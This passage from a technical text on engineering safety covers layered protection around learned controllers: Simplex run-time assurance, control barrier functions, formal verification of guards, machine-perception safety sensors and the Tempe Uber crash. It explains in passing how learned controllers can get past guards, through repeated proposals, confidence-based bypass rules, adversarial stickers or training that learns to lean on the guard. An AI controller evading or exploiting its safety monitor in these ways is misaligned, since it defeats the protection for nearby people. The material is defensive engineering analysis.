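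Bloomfield and Rushby consider two diverse AI systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands. They call it naive to multiply the two failure rates and claim one failure in 100 million. There is little doubt that diverse systems are usually more reliable than single ones, but nobody has a feasible way to validate independence or predict how much more reliable a given pair will be. They also doubt that engineers will run out of hard cases as they deal with more of them.

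Engineers can claim for an ensemble only the joint failure rate they have measured, and only under the conditions in which they measured it. Under the 3/n rule, demonstrating a tenfold reduction takes about 30 errors by the first model, none of which the second repeats. If the first model errs once in 1,000 demands, collecting those errors takes around 30,000 demands, which must include hard scenes in realistic proportions. For most ensembles, it is more useful to claim only that, like any learned guard, they make demands on the simple protective layer less frequent.

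### Attack as a common cause

In 2017, intruders put malware, later named Triton, on the controllers of the safety instrumented system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led to the malware's discovery, and nobody was hurt. The case alarmed engineers because the intruders had targeted the layer that protects people when all other layers have failed.

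Failure probabilities are of little use in assessing a cyberattack, because an intruder can deliberately disable the shutdown system and then overheat the reactor. For every layer the intruder can reach, β (the fraction of failures that share a cause) is effectively 1, however well those layers performed in their yearly tests. A spring-loaded relief valve still gives its full protection because no network connects to it.

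Attackers can also target an ensemble through its inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby mention patterns that can be stuck on real objects to make a model misread those objects, and universal patterns that disrupt any image classifier. A single printed sticker could cause errors in two vision models watching the same bench, but it would not affect a light curtain.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, who helped show that separately written programs fail together, has a more basic objection to counting layers. She argues that many accidents come from interactions among parts that all work as designed, so no calculation of failure probabilities includes these accidents.

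Suppose the arm at the packing bench pins a worker's wrist against a box. The light curtain has detected the worker, the contactors have cut the power and the brakes have locked. Each part has worked as designed, but the arm is now holding the wrist in place because the design treated power off with the brakes on as the safe state.

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of everything that gives instructions or receives feedback, including operators and managers as well as machines. For each instruction, they ask whether it would be dangerous in any of four ways:

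- nobody gives it when it is needed
- somebody gives it when it does harm
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or lasts too long.

Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could arise, for instance because a controller has a false picture of the situation. For the instruction "apply the brakes", the second and fourth questions lead to the pinned wrist. The designer can then add a way to release the brakes by hand, or limit how hard the arm can press.

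The method suits learned controllers in one respect, because analysts don't need to know how a model works inside to ask what would happen if it gave a particular instruction at a bad time. By asking this, they could catch the reactor optimiser that reduces the plant's safety margin by running close to the shutdown temperature, even though no component breaks.

Defenders of layered analysis can accept most of this. Bloomfield and Rushby's eight steps already include a search for such hazards, and the aircraft accidents they trace to requirements fit Leveson's argument well. Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend defence in depth. A protective layer can help even when no component has failed. For example, a relief valve opens at its set pressure whether a pump failed or two working controllers acted against each other.

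STPA also does not produce a frequency, so an owner cannot use it to decide whether a shutdown system needs to meet SIL 1 or SIL 3. Leveson's side can reply that a frequency is misleading if it omits the interactions that cause many accidents. Both objections are sound, and engineers can address them by running STPA first and then applying the layer analysis to the scenarios it finds. Some of those scenarios, like the pinned wrist, will have no meaningful failure rate, and the designer has to remove them by changing the machine.

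## A simple controller that overrides a learned one

A light curtain or a shutdown system stops a machine. A guard can also take control of the machine, steer it out of danger and then return control to the original controller. Engineers call this run-time assurance. The best-known version, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s, when control engineers wanted to try new controllers on dangerous equipment without first proving them safe, a problem that learned controllers also pose.

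A Simplex system has a learned controller that does the job well most of the time, a backup controller that engineers can verify because it is simple, and a monitor that chooses between them. The backup only has to keep the machine safe, so it may do the job badly or not at all. In each control cycle:

1. Sensors measure the machine's state, such as its position and speed.
2. The learned controller proposes a command.
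3. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
4. If the backup could still recover from that state, the machine carries out the command.
5. If not, the monitor discards the command and the backup takes over.
6. The backup stays in charge until the machine is well clear of danger, and then the learned controller resumes.

The backup's recovery region is the set of states from which it can recover without breaking a limit on the way. The safety argument depends on this region and on the backup, not on how the learned controller arrived at its command.

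### Why the switch has to come early

Suppose a cart that brings boxes to the packing bench must stay at least 0.5 m from anyone standing in its path. A learned controller drives it at up to 2 m/s, and the backup only brakes, at 2 m/s². The brakes engage 0.3 seconds after the monitor's sensors take a reading.

A monitor that waited until the cart reached the 0.5 m limit would be far too late. The cart covers 0.6 m in 0.3 seconds, so it would hit the person at full speed before the brakes had any effect. Braking then takes another v²/(2 × 2), or 1 m. At full speed the monitor therefore has to switch 1.6 m before the limit, when the person is still 2.1 m away. For a distance d in metres and a speed v in metres per second, the backup can recover as long as

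d ≥ 0.5 + 0.3v + v²/4

At 1 m/s this gives 1.05 m, which is enough only if the cart doesn't speed up before the brakes engage. If the learned controller is accelerating at 2 m/s², the cart reaches 1.6 m/s in those 0.3 seconds and needs 1.53 m. The monitor must either assume the worst command in every cycle or predict the effect of the actual one, as in step 3.

The formula also assumes a dry floor. If spilled water halves the braking to 1 m/s², the cart needs 3.1 m to stop from full speed, so a monitor that switches at 2.1 m will act too late to keep the cart from hitting someone.

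### Finding the recovery region

Engineers can calculate the recovery region with one line of algebra for a cart that brakes in a straight line, but for most machines they can only estimate it. They have to err on the small side, because the monitor will act too late in any state they wrongly count as recoverable.

*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) estimated the region for a pendulum that a motor balances upright on the end of a rotating arm. A small neural network balanced the pendulum, with a standard linear controller as the backup. An instability index combined the two angles and two speeds into one number, which was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated region. When a push drove the index too high, the backup took over until the index fell below 0.1. Without a gap between the thresholds for taking over and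 handing back control, the two controllers could keep switching back and forth.

To check the estimate, Nesti and colleagues varied the physical parameters in a simulation by 5 percent and searched the edge of the estimated region for states from which the backup failed. They found none, but sampling can't prove that none exist. They also left out the prediction in step 3 to save computing time. They accept that a guarantee would need the prediction, but their estimated region was so conservative that leaving it out never caused problems.

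The network and the backup ran on the same chip in separate partitions. The network ran under Linux without direct access to the sensors or motor, and the monitor also checked that the network's commands arrived on time. This design protects the backup from crashes and intruders on the Linux side, but a fault in the chip or its power supply would still disable both.

When designers can't write equations that cover every dangerous situation, they sometimes use fixed zones instead. On a rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s, the same researchers limited the speed to 1.5 m/s near an obstacle and 1 m/s nearer still, and then stopped the rover until an operator cleared it. They set the zones by experiment because the wheels slid on the corridor floor. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard sent a stop command within a tenth of a second.

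They made the side zones smaller because larger ones would have kept stopping the rover in a corridor two metres wide. They justified this by saying that the network could not command more than 1 m/s, but this makes the guard depend on the component it is supposed to protect against. In a later test, they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. This invalidated their justification for the smaller zones, although the rover still reached the end of the course.

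A cautious estimate makes the backup take over when it doesn't need to. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, reduced these unnecessary takeovers for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of a planned path. How far the robot can stray and still recover depends on how the path bends, so they calculated a separate safe region for each range of curvature in advance. This took about 100 minutes per backup controller on a laptop. As the robot drives, the monitor combines only the regions for the bends just ahead, so it can allow larger errors than it could with a single region covering every possible bend. The robot also has a slow backup that can recover from larger errors and a faster one that takes over once the error has shrunk.

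To test the system, Jäger and colleagues made the main controller steer the wrong way. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the calculation, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m, and the monitor had to look only one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead. The results were very different when the physics didn't match the equations.

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Largest error, simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | Largest error, real robot |
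|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.3 m | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.2 m | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.8 m | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.5 m | 0.7 m |

Only the longest look-ahead, 0.75 seconds, kept the real robot within the 1 m limit in every test. The researchers found that setting by trial, so the mathematical guarantee now rests partly on test results. In those tests the backup took over 70 times without the robot breaking the limit. By the 3/n rule, that rules out a failure rate above about one in 23 takeovers, which would support a claim of SIL 1 at most.

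A neural network that imitates a human driver then steered the robot round an urban test track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. In three runs the error stayed below 0.42 m, and the backup took over about once per run, for roughly a second. These results are encouraging, but three runs are very few.

### Correcting each command

Simplex switches abruptly from one controller to the other. A control barrier function lets the learned controller keep driving and changes each command only as much as safety requires. The designer chooses a function h of the machine's state x that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. If the state changes according to x′ = f(x, u), where u is the command, the filter permits only commands for which

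dh/dt = ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

The designer also chooses α, a positive constant. Far from the edge, h is large and is allowed to fall quickly. The permitted rate of fall shrinks with h and reaches zero at the edge. A machine that starts inside the region therefore stays inside, provided the equations are right and a permitted command always exists.

For the cart, let h be the distance left before the 0.5 m limit, and suppose the command sets the speed v directly. Driving towards the person reduces h at the rate v, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 1 per second, the cart may travel at 2 m/s when it is 2 m from the limit, 1 m/s at 1 m and 0.1 m/s at 0.1 m. If the learned controller outputs 2 m/s with 1 m left, the filter passes on 1 m/s, the nearest permitted speed. If the cart always drives at the highest permitted speed, h shrinks as e^(−αt). Starting from 2 m, the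 cart has about 0.1 m left after three seconds, and it never reaches the limit.

A larger α lets the cart drive fast for longer but requires harder braking. With α at 1, the cart never has to brake harder than the 2 m/s² it can manage. With α at 4, the filter would allow full speed until 0.5 m from the limit, but the cart needs 1 m to stop. Compared with Simplex, the filter gives a smoother ride but intervenes earlier. With α at 1, it starts slowing the cart 2 m from the limit, whereas the Simplex backup could wait until 1 m. These figures leave out the 0.3-second delay, which a real filter has to include.

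A robot arm has several joints and many limits, so in each cycle the filter has to solve a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the proposed one. Jäger and colleagues point out that for some machines, nobody can guarantee that the calculation will finish in time. Near a limit, small fluctuations can also turn the correction on and off rapidly, which makes the movement jerky and wears out the motors.

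The limits can also conflict. Suppose the cart is 0.3 m from its limit for the person in front, and a forklift approaching from behind at 1 m/s is 0.4 m from the limit at the rear. With α at 1, the rule for the person permits at most 0.3 m/s, while the rule for the forklift requires at least 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 m/s. No speed satisfies both, so the guarantee no longer holds, and the designer needs to decide beforehand which rule to relax. Simplex would not solve this problem either, because no backup can keep the cart safe once it is trapped between the person and the forklift.

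### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Aviation has a standard for these designs, ASTM F3269. ASTM International, a standards body, first published it for drones in 2017 and extended it to aircraft systems generally in 2021. It describes how to use monitors and recovery functions to keep a complex function's behaviour within limits. The complex function can then have less assurance than its hazards would otherwise require, but the parts that keep it within limits still need the full level of assurance for those hazards.

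The F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system is the best-known example in service, although the controller it overrides is a human pilot. A computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, flies the escape and returns control to the pilot. It doesn't need to predict what the pilot will do or determine whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted.

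The system's designers ranked three requirements from most to least important: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept taking over the controls. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Triggering this late leaves less margin for error in the map or the prediction, but it will probably save more pilots than a more cautious system that they would switch off.

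The US Air Force began fitting the system in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots, including a trainee who passed out in a hard turn. This is strong evidence that run-time assurance works outside the laboratory, but calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the times the system should have acted and didn't. The problem is also easier than most robots' in one respect, because the terrain is fixed and mapped. A robot's guard has to detect moving people, which may require learned perception.

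### Retries and poor sensors

Classic Simplex assumes that the learned controller makes one proposal per cycle and that the monitor has an accurate measurement of the state. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions.

Many planners propose another command after a rejection, or submit several at once. Suppose a guard wrongly passes 5 percent of dangerous commands, its errors are independent, and the planner proposes only dangerous commands. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent, after ten tries and 92 percent after 50. This can happen even if the planner isn't trying to evade the guard.

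The remedy is for the guard to determine the whole set of permitted commands before it considers any proposal. A command belongs in the set only if it is safe in every state consistent with the sensor readings. The guard then fails only if the set includes a dangerous command by mistake, no matter how many proposals the learned controller tries. Wan and colleagues prove that limiting the chance of this mistake also limits the chance that any learned controller, even a malicious one, gets an unsafe proposal carried out.

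A company with such a guard could retrain or replace the packing model without redoing the safety argument, as long as the guard and a verified backup stayed the same and the model could reach the motors only through the guard. A rule that skips the check whenever the model's confidence score is high would let the model bypass the guard.

Poor sensors are harder to deal with. Suppose the cart is 2.5 m from a person at full speed, which is safe on a dry floor but not on a wet one, and its sensors can barely tell the two apart. Let δ measure how different the readings are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if nobody could confuse them. Wan and colleagues prove that, for any guard,

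chance of permitting full speed when wet + chance of refusing it when dry + δ ≥ 1

If δ is 0.1 and the guard refuses full speed on only 5 percent of dry floors, it must permit full speed on at least 85 percent of wet ones. No algorithm can avoid this. The owner can keep the floor dry, fit a sensor that detects water, limit the cart to a speed that is safe on wet or dry floors, or let the backup take over. The results are mathematical, with no accompanying experiments. Like every guarantee in this section, they hold only if the backup works and the physical model is accurate.

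### Checking the task as well as the movement

A guard that only prevents collisions may still let a vehicle fail its mission. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated cars whose planner gave faulty orders, such as to skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or use too much fuel to finish. A Simplex guard that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, and the cars completed 44 percent of their missions with or without it. A guard that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed raised this to 73 percent over 108 runs. In a smaller test where a learned controller chose the manoeuvres, success rose from 28 to 75 percent.

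In all 30 failed runs with the new guard, the backup had taken over but could not rescue the mission, and 24 of these runs also involved a driving safety failure. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the backup, which slowed the car and kept it in its lane, was too weak, particularly in dense traffic. Detecting a bad command is of little use once the backup can no longer recover the car. Predicting further ahead helped up to a point. Missions succeeded in 52 percent of runs when the guard predicted one step ahead, 72 percent with four steps and 73 percent with eight.

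Designers should put only the few rules that prevent injury in the separate protective layer, so that it stays small. For example, the layer should keep the machine out of a restricted zone, where there may be people, but it need not enforce checkpoints, since missing one is usually only poor service.

Such rules refer to zones, people and tasks, so a monitor can check them only if something identifies these in the camera images. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a research agenda for doing this with a neuro-symbolic approach, which combines neural networks with explicit logic. Neural networks would describe the scene as objects and relations, with a measure of uncertainty for each. Tests would show where the networks tend to fail, and formal analysis would supply rules for a Simplex monitor to enforce.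 The monitor would block single commands for minor violations and hand control to the backup for serious ones. The learned controller would also be allowed to do less as uncertainty increased.

The agenda sets out problems to solve and does not test the whole system. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge its main weakness: if the network leaves a pedestrian out of the scene, even a monitor with perfect logic can fail to stop the car from hitting them.

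### Models that come to rely on the guard

Training can undo some of a guard's protection. If the guard corrects commands while the model is learning, its training never includes the collisions those commands would have caused. The cart's model might learn to drive at full speed towards people because the brakes always come on in time, much as the reactor optimiser settled just below the shutdown temperature.

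The backup then acts far more often than its designers expected, like the reactor's shutdown system. The model would also be more dangerous if it were moved to a cart with a different guard, or if a technician switched the guard off for maintenance.

Developers can penalise each intervention during training, so the model learns to stay away from the limits. They can also run the trained model in simulation with the guard off to see what it does alone. Once the cart is in service, the owner should count takeovers, as process plants count demands on their shutdown systems.

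### Proving the guard correct

A guard is small enough to verify formally, which means proving mathematically that it meets its specification for every permitted input. Tests can check only some combinations of distance and speed. Experts have traditionally needed years to write formal proofs by hand, so few companies outside aviation and similar industries could afford them.

AI is now reducing that cost. In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had proved safety properties of 123 open-source libraries. РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* (2026) reports that Claude turned existing tests into mathematical specifications and proved that 239 entry points into the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, too many for people to check, so a separate program, Rocq, checked them. When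 Claude found a bug, it could repair the code and prove the new version.

Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that unreliable AI can do this work because the proof checker rejects any nonsense the model writes, and the model has to try again. Engineers therefore need to trust the checker, which is a small program, but not the model. Zheng and colleagues recommend the same division of labour for guards, where AI may draft a monitor but an independent tool has to establish that it is correct.

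For the cart, engineers might ask for a proof that the code orders full braking whenever d is less than 0.5 + 0.3v + v²/4, for every possible reading. The proof would rule out rounding errors, overflows and forgotten cases. But it would be valid even if the formula were unsafe, and the formula assumes that the person is standing still. If the person walks towards the cart at 1.5 m/s and the guard switches at 2.1 m, the cart will still be moving at about 1.3 m/s when they collide.

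Metz makes the same point about software in general in *Cyber Defence*: somebody has to write the specification first, and designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong in use. Anthropic's project avoided much of this problem because "does not crash" is a sensible requirement for almost any program. There is no such ready-made requirement for how far a cart should stay from a person.

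Another Anthropic experiment suggests that having the right rule matters a lot. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 searched for 21 known bugs by writing informal arguments that the code obeyed its rules. It found all 21 when researchers supplied the rule each bug broke, but only eight when it had to infer the rules from the code.

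A proof also covers only the parts of the system it describes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes a memory error found while testing a verified data-compression program. The error was in the underlying runtime software, which the proof did not cover. Anthropic's proofs apply to single-threaded programs in a simulated Linux environment. The cart's guard also depends on its sensor drivers, timing and brakes.

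Cheaper proofs will probably help robot makers more than aircraft makers, who already verify their software well and whose remaining problems are in the requirements. Formal verification may always have been too expensive for a small robotics company, which might now be able to afford it.

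## Protective layers that depend on machine perception

A pressure switch on a reactor measures the hazard directly, so it works the same way whatever made the pressure rise. No switch can do this for a child stepping off a kerb. A car passes within a metre of lamp posts and parked vans all day but must stop for the child, so its guard has to distinguish the child from these objects and predict where the child will go. Like a guard that has to distinguish a hand from a cup, it needs a learned model, probably trained on much the same pictures as the model that drives the car.

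The alternative is a guard with its own, simpler perception, like the automatic emergency braking on ordinary cars. Such a guard covers only some of the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests which found that current systems helped somewhat with rear-end collisions and not at all with side-on collisions at intersections. They also give the opposing view that a small set of simple guards might be enough, because crashes begin in many ways but in the last second a car can only brake or swerve.

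### What safety sensors detect

Machine builders grade safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e, under ISO 13849. Level c allows up to three dangerous failures per million hours, level d up to one, and level e up to one per ten million hours.

| Sensor | What it detects | Typical or certified level | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | Anything that blocks a beam at the boundary | Up to PL e | Anyone already past the boundary |
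| Safety laser scanner | Surfaces in one flat plane | PL d | Heads, arms and loads above the plane |
| Bumper or pressure mat | Contact or weight | Usually PL d | Anything that has not touched it yet |
| 3D time-of-flight camera | Distance to surfaces in a volume | PL c | People hidden behind objects |
| 3D ultrasonic sensor | Echoes from a volume | PL d, SIL 2 | People hidden behind objects |
| Camera with learned detection | Patterns that resemble a person | SIL 1 | Hidden people, and people unlike those in its training data |

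The two 3D sensors that do not use machine learning are recent. SICK, the German company that developed the light curtain in 1952, makes the time-of-flight camera, which measures distance by timing reflected light. On a vehicle, the camera detects obstacles above the plane of the laser scanner, and beside a robot it detects a person's upper body and arms, according to Robotics and Automation News (2023). Sonair makes the ultrasonic sensor, which has a dangerous failure rate below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, according to All About Industries.

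Engineers can specify exactly what a simple sensor has to detect. A light curtain that detects fingers, for example, must respond to a rod 14 mm thick. A technician can check it every morning by pushing such a rod through the beams, but nobody can make an equivalent test object for a system that has to recognize a person.

### Learned detectors

Certified learned detectors still seem to be rare. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces a certificate at SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, for a camera sensor that stops a machine, or keeps it from starting, when a person is in a critical zone. The company says it is the first camera sensor of its kind to be certified. A buyer would want to know whether the certified failure rate covers people the model fails to recognise or only faults in the electronics.

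Other makers sell learned detection mainly as a warning. ifm (2026) describes its camera for construction and farm machines as an additional layer of protection that gives operators earlier warnings and fewer false alarms. SICK's *VISIONARY A-ASSIST* offers a learned detector to "warn and assist", although users can also program it to stop a machine. More ambitious systems are in development. NVIDIA reports that Agility, maker of the humanoid robot Digit, is building NVIDIA's safety computer and software into its human-detection system. A project at the German university RPTU aims to produce a detector for humanoids and a procedure for certifying it.

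*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026), from a Fraunhofer research institute in Munich, shows how far an ordinary detector can fall short of the lower grades. In the researchers' laboratory, three ceiling cameras watch a robot arm that shares the floor with people and driverless carts. The arm must stop for people but keep working when a cart passes, so the system must tell people from carts.

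In tests by Kurzidem and colleagues, the detector missed 1,897 of the 7,532 people in the images, or 25 percent. They deliberately included hard cases, so the rate in everyday use would probably be lower. Their target was performance level b (PL b), which allows fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. They calculated that checking nine frames in a row would be enough, because the probability of missing a person in all nine would be 0.2518⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

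As they point out, this is valid only if a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next no more likely. Their own examples suggest that it does make one more likely. The detector had trouble with a person bending to tie a shoe, a person behind a large box, and people in protective suits, all of whom look much the same nine frames later. Clothing is enough of a problem that Omron sells a camera trained specially to detect workers in cleanroom suits, which BitCity's *OMRON presenta una nuova telecamera per il rilevamento umano* (2026) says distort the shape of the body.

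The calculation also compares a chance of failure per approach with a rate of failure per hour, which is valid only if someone approaches the arm about once an hour. At 100 approaches an hour, there would be 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour even if the frames were independent, which is 40 times the limit.

As a fallback, Kurzidem and colleagues added conventional software that detects motion. It should detect the person tying a shoe, but not someone who has fainted, and it also reacts to the carts. If the arm stops for every movement, the learned detector no longer serves its purpose, but letting that detector cancel the alarm when it reports a cart would mean the fallback is no longer independent.

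### How far away a person has to be

A guard also has to detect people early enough. The braking formula for the cart assumed that the person was standing still. Robot standards have a formula for speed and separation monitoring, in which a robot slows or stops as people approach, and it includes the person's movement:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds at which the person and the robot approach each other. T_r is the reaction time before the brakes engage, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is how far it moves while stopping. C allows for a hand that reaches into the area before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

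Suppose the packing arm moves towards the worker at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3. Kurzidem and colleagues use 1.6 m/s for a walking person. The last column adds 0.3 seconds for a learned model to process images.

| Part of the distance | Fast sensor | With 0.3 s more delay |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 0.64 m | 1.12 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 0.10 m | 0.40 m |
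| Robot's movement while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowance for reach | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Position errors | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Total | 1.19 m | 1.97 m |

The delay adds 0.78 m, which is 0.3 seconds multiplied by the combined speed of 2.6 m/s. If the bench has room for only 1.19 m, the arm would have to slow to about 0.27 m/s, assuming it brakes equally hard. Waiting for nine frames from a camera that takes 30 a second takes about the same 0.3 seconds, so this remedy for missed people requires a slower robot or a larger safety zone. The formula also does not account for a person the camera never detects.

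### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the car's software recorded. The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane, and the woman was crossing from its left.

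| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
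| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never identified her as crossing the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew about this hazard and trained its operators for it with motorised dummies.

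The software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. It hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Based on the recorded speeds, braking at the software's limit of 7 m/s² throughout those 1.2 seconds would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph.

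The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the automated driving system was on. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. In 17 of them, its system slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at under 10 mph.

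That left the operator as the last layer. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and it rarely checked the camera recordings of them. People are poor at watching for failures in a machine that seldom fails, and they get worse as the machine improves. Under the rules used in process plants, this operator would not have counted as a protection layer, because she had no timely alarm and only seconds to act.

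Uber fixed much of this within nine months. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, removed the one-second pause, changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and put a second operator back in the car. In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact.

### Proposed remedies

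The car in Tempe already had lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras but failed in combining and interpreting their data, so adding different kinds of sensor would not have been enough. Bloomfield and Rushby write that better methods of combining sensors are now in use, but that nobody knows how to assure them. They favour software that predicts what its sensors should detect next and investigates any mismatch. If a car ahead disappears, the software might infer that another vehicle is hiding it, and slow down. But if the system cannot detect white trucks against clouds, it will predict a scene without white trucks, and its sensors will appear to confirm the prediction.

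Cross-checking two separate perception systems can miss errors because their errors are correlated, and when the systems disagree, it doesn't show which one is right. Stopping at every disagreement is safe for most robot arms, but in a car it could cause constant false alarms. Like other learned guards, a second perception system is mainly useful for reducing the number of emergency stops.

A more promising remedy is to detect objects without classifying them. In Tempe, a guard that only tracked a solid object moving towards the car's lane would have had no classification to change. Some robot makers already do this. Sensory Robotics (2026) sells a certified system that slows a robot as a person approaches and stops it if "someone or something" gets too close. Robotics 24/7's *Mantis Robotics achieves safety certification for fenceless, high-speed industrial robot* describes an arm with built-in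 range sensing and safety functions certified to PL d.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe an earlier design for cars, Perception Simplex, that puts this idea on a mathematical footing. A learned system drives, and a conventional program looks for obstacles in the lidar data. If the program finds one in the way that the learned system has missed, it stops the car. Its developers worked out from the geometry of the laser beams that it must detect any obstacle at distance x whose height y satisfies

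y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. The car's safe speed follows from this. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 m. The program is then certain to detect a child 0.9 m tall from 70 m away. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in that distance from 26 m/s, or 58 mph. A person lying on the road, 0.3 m high, is certain to be detected only from 10 m, which limits the car to about 19 mph.

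The drawback is that such a guard stops for everything. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the main system correctly judges that a cardboard box is safe to drive over, but the backup brakes hard anyway. At the packing bench, the guard would stop the arm at every handover, as the light curtain does.

Narrowing the conditions can reduce these stops. Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, into much smaller "micro-ODDs", each with its own simple guard. The guard might be a forward radar with emergency braking in traffic, and a camera with conventional software that looks further ahead and adjusts the speed on a motorway. *Intelligent sensing for a safer, smarter factory*, in Manufacturers' Monthly, describes how factories already do something similar when they switch a laser scanner between protective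 zones for automatic running and manual work.

Something has to select the right guard, and a wrong choice could leave the car with a guard designed to detect a different danger. Bloomfield and Rushby think this selection may be simple enough to assure. Selection would be easy at the bench, where a switch under the handover tray could limit the arm to low speed and force while the curtain is off. It is harder on city streets, where one junction can contain a cyclist, a delivery van and a school crossing at the same time.

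### Letting the guard use learned outputs

Synergistic Simplex, the design that Bansal and colleagues propose, reduces unnecessary stops by letting the guard use some of what the learned system perceives. Safety standards normally forbid this. Whether they allow it depends on how the output relates to the function that the guard is checking, which here is obstacle detection:

- The guard may use an output if neither function feeds into the other. Their example is lane detection.
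- It may not use anything that feeds into the learned obstacle detector, such as a shared step that cleans up the images, because one error there could blind both the detector and the guard.
- They leave out anything that depends on the obstacle detector's results, because it would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

With lane information, the guard brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores those further to the side. Bansal and colleagues prove that if the obstacle detector fails and lane detection works, the car is as safe as under Perception Simplex. They also assume that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away.

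They tested the design in simulation by making the learned driver miss an obstacle, with ten runs for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | Collided in all 10 runs | Finished all 10 |
| Perception Simplex | Stopped safely in all 10 | Finished 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | Stopped safely in all 10 | Finished 7, with no collisions |

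The guard can also send the obstacle's position back to the driving software to get a new plan, and brake only if that plan is unsafe too. In a separate simulation with a different planner, this let the car finish 29 of 39 runs.

The improvement from one finished run to seven is large, but the runs were on clear, daylit roads without traffic, and ten runs without a collision are weak evidence about rare failures. The proof also depends on a narrow definition of independence, which requires only that no data passes between lane detection and obstacle detection. Low sun on a wet road could still cause both to fail, and the guard might then place an obstacle in the wrong lane and fail to brake.

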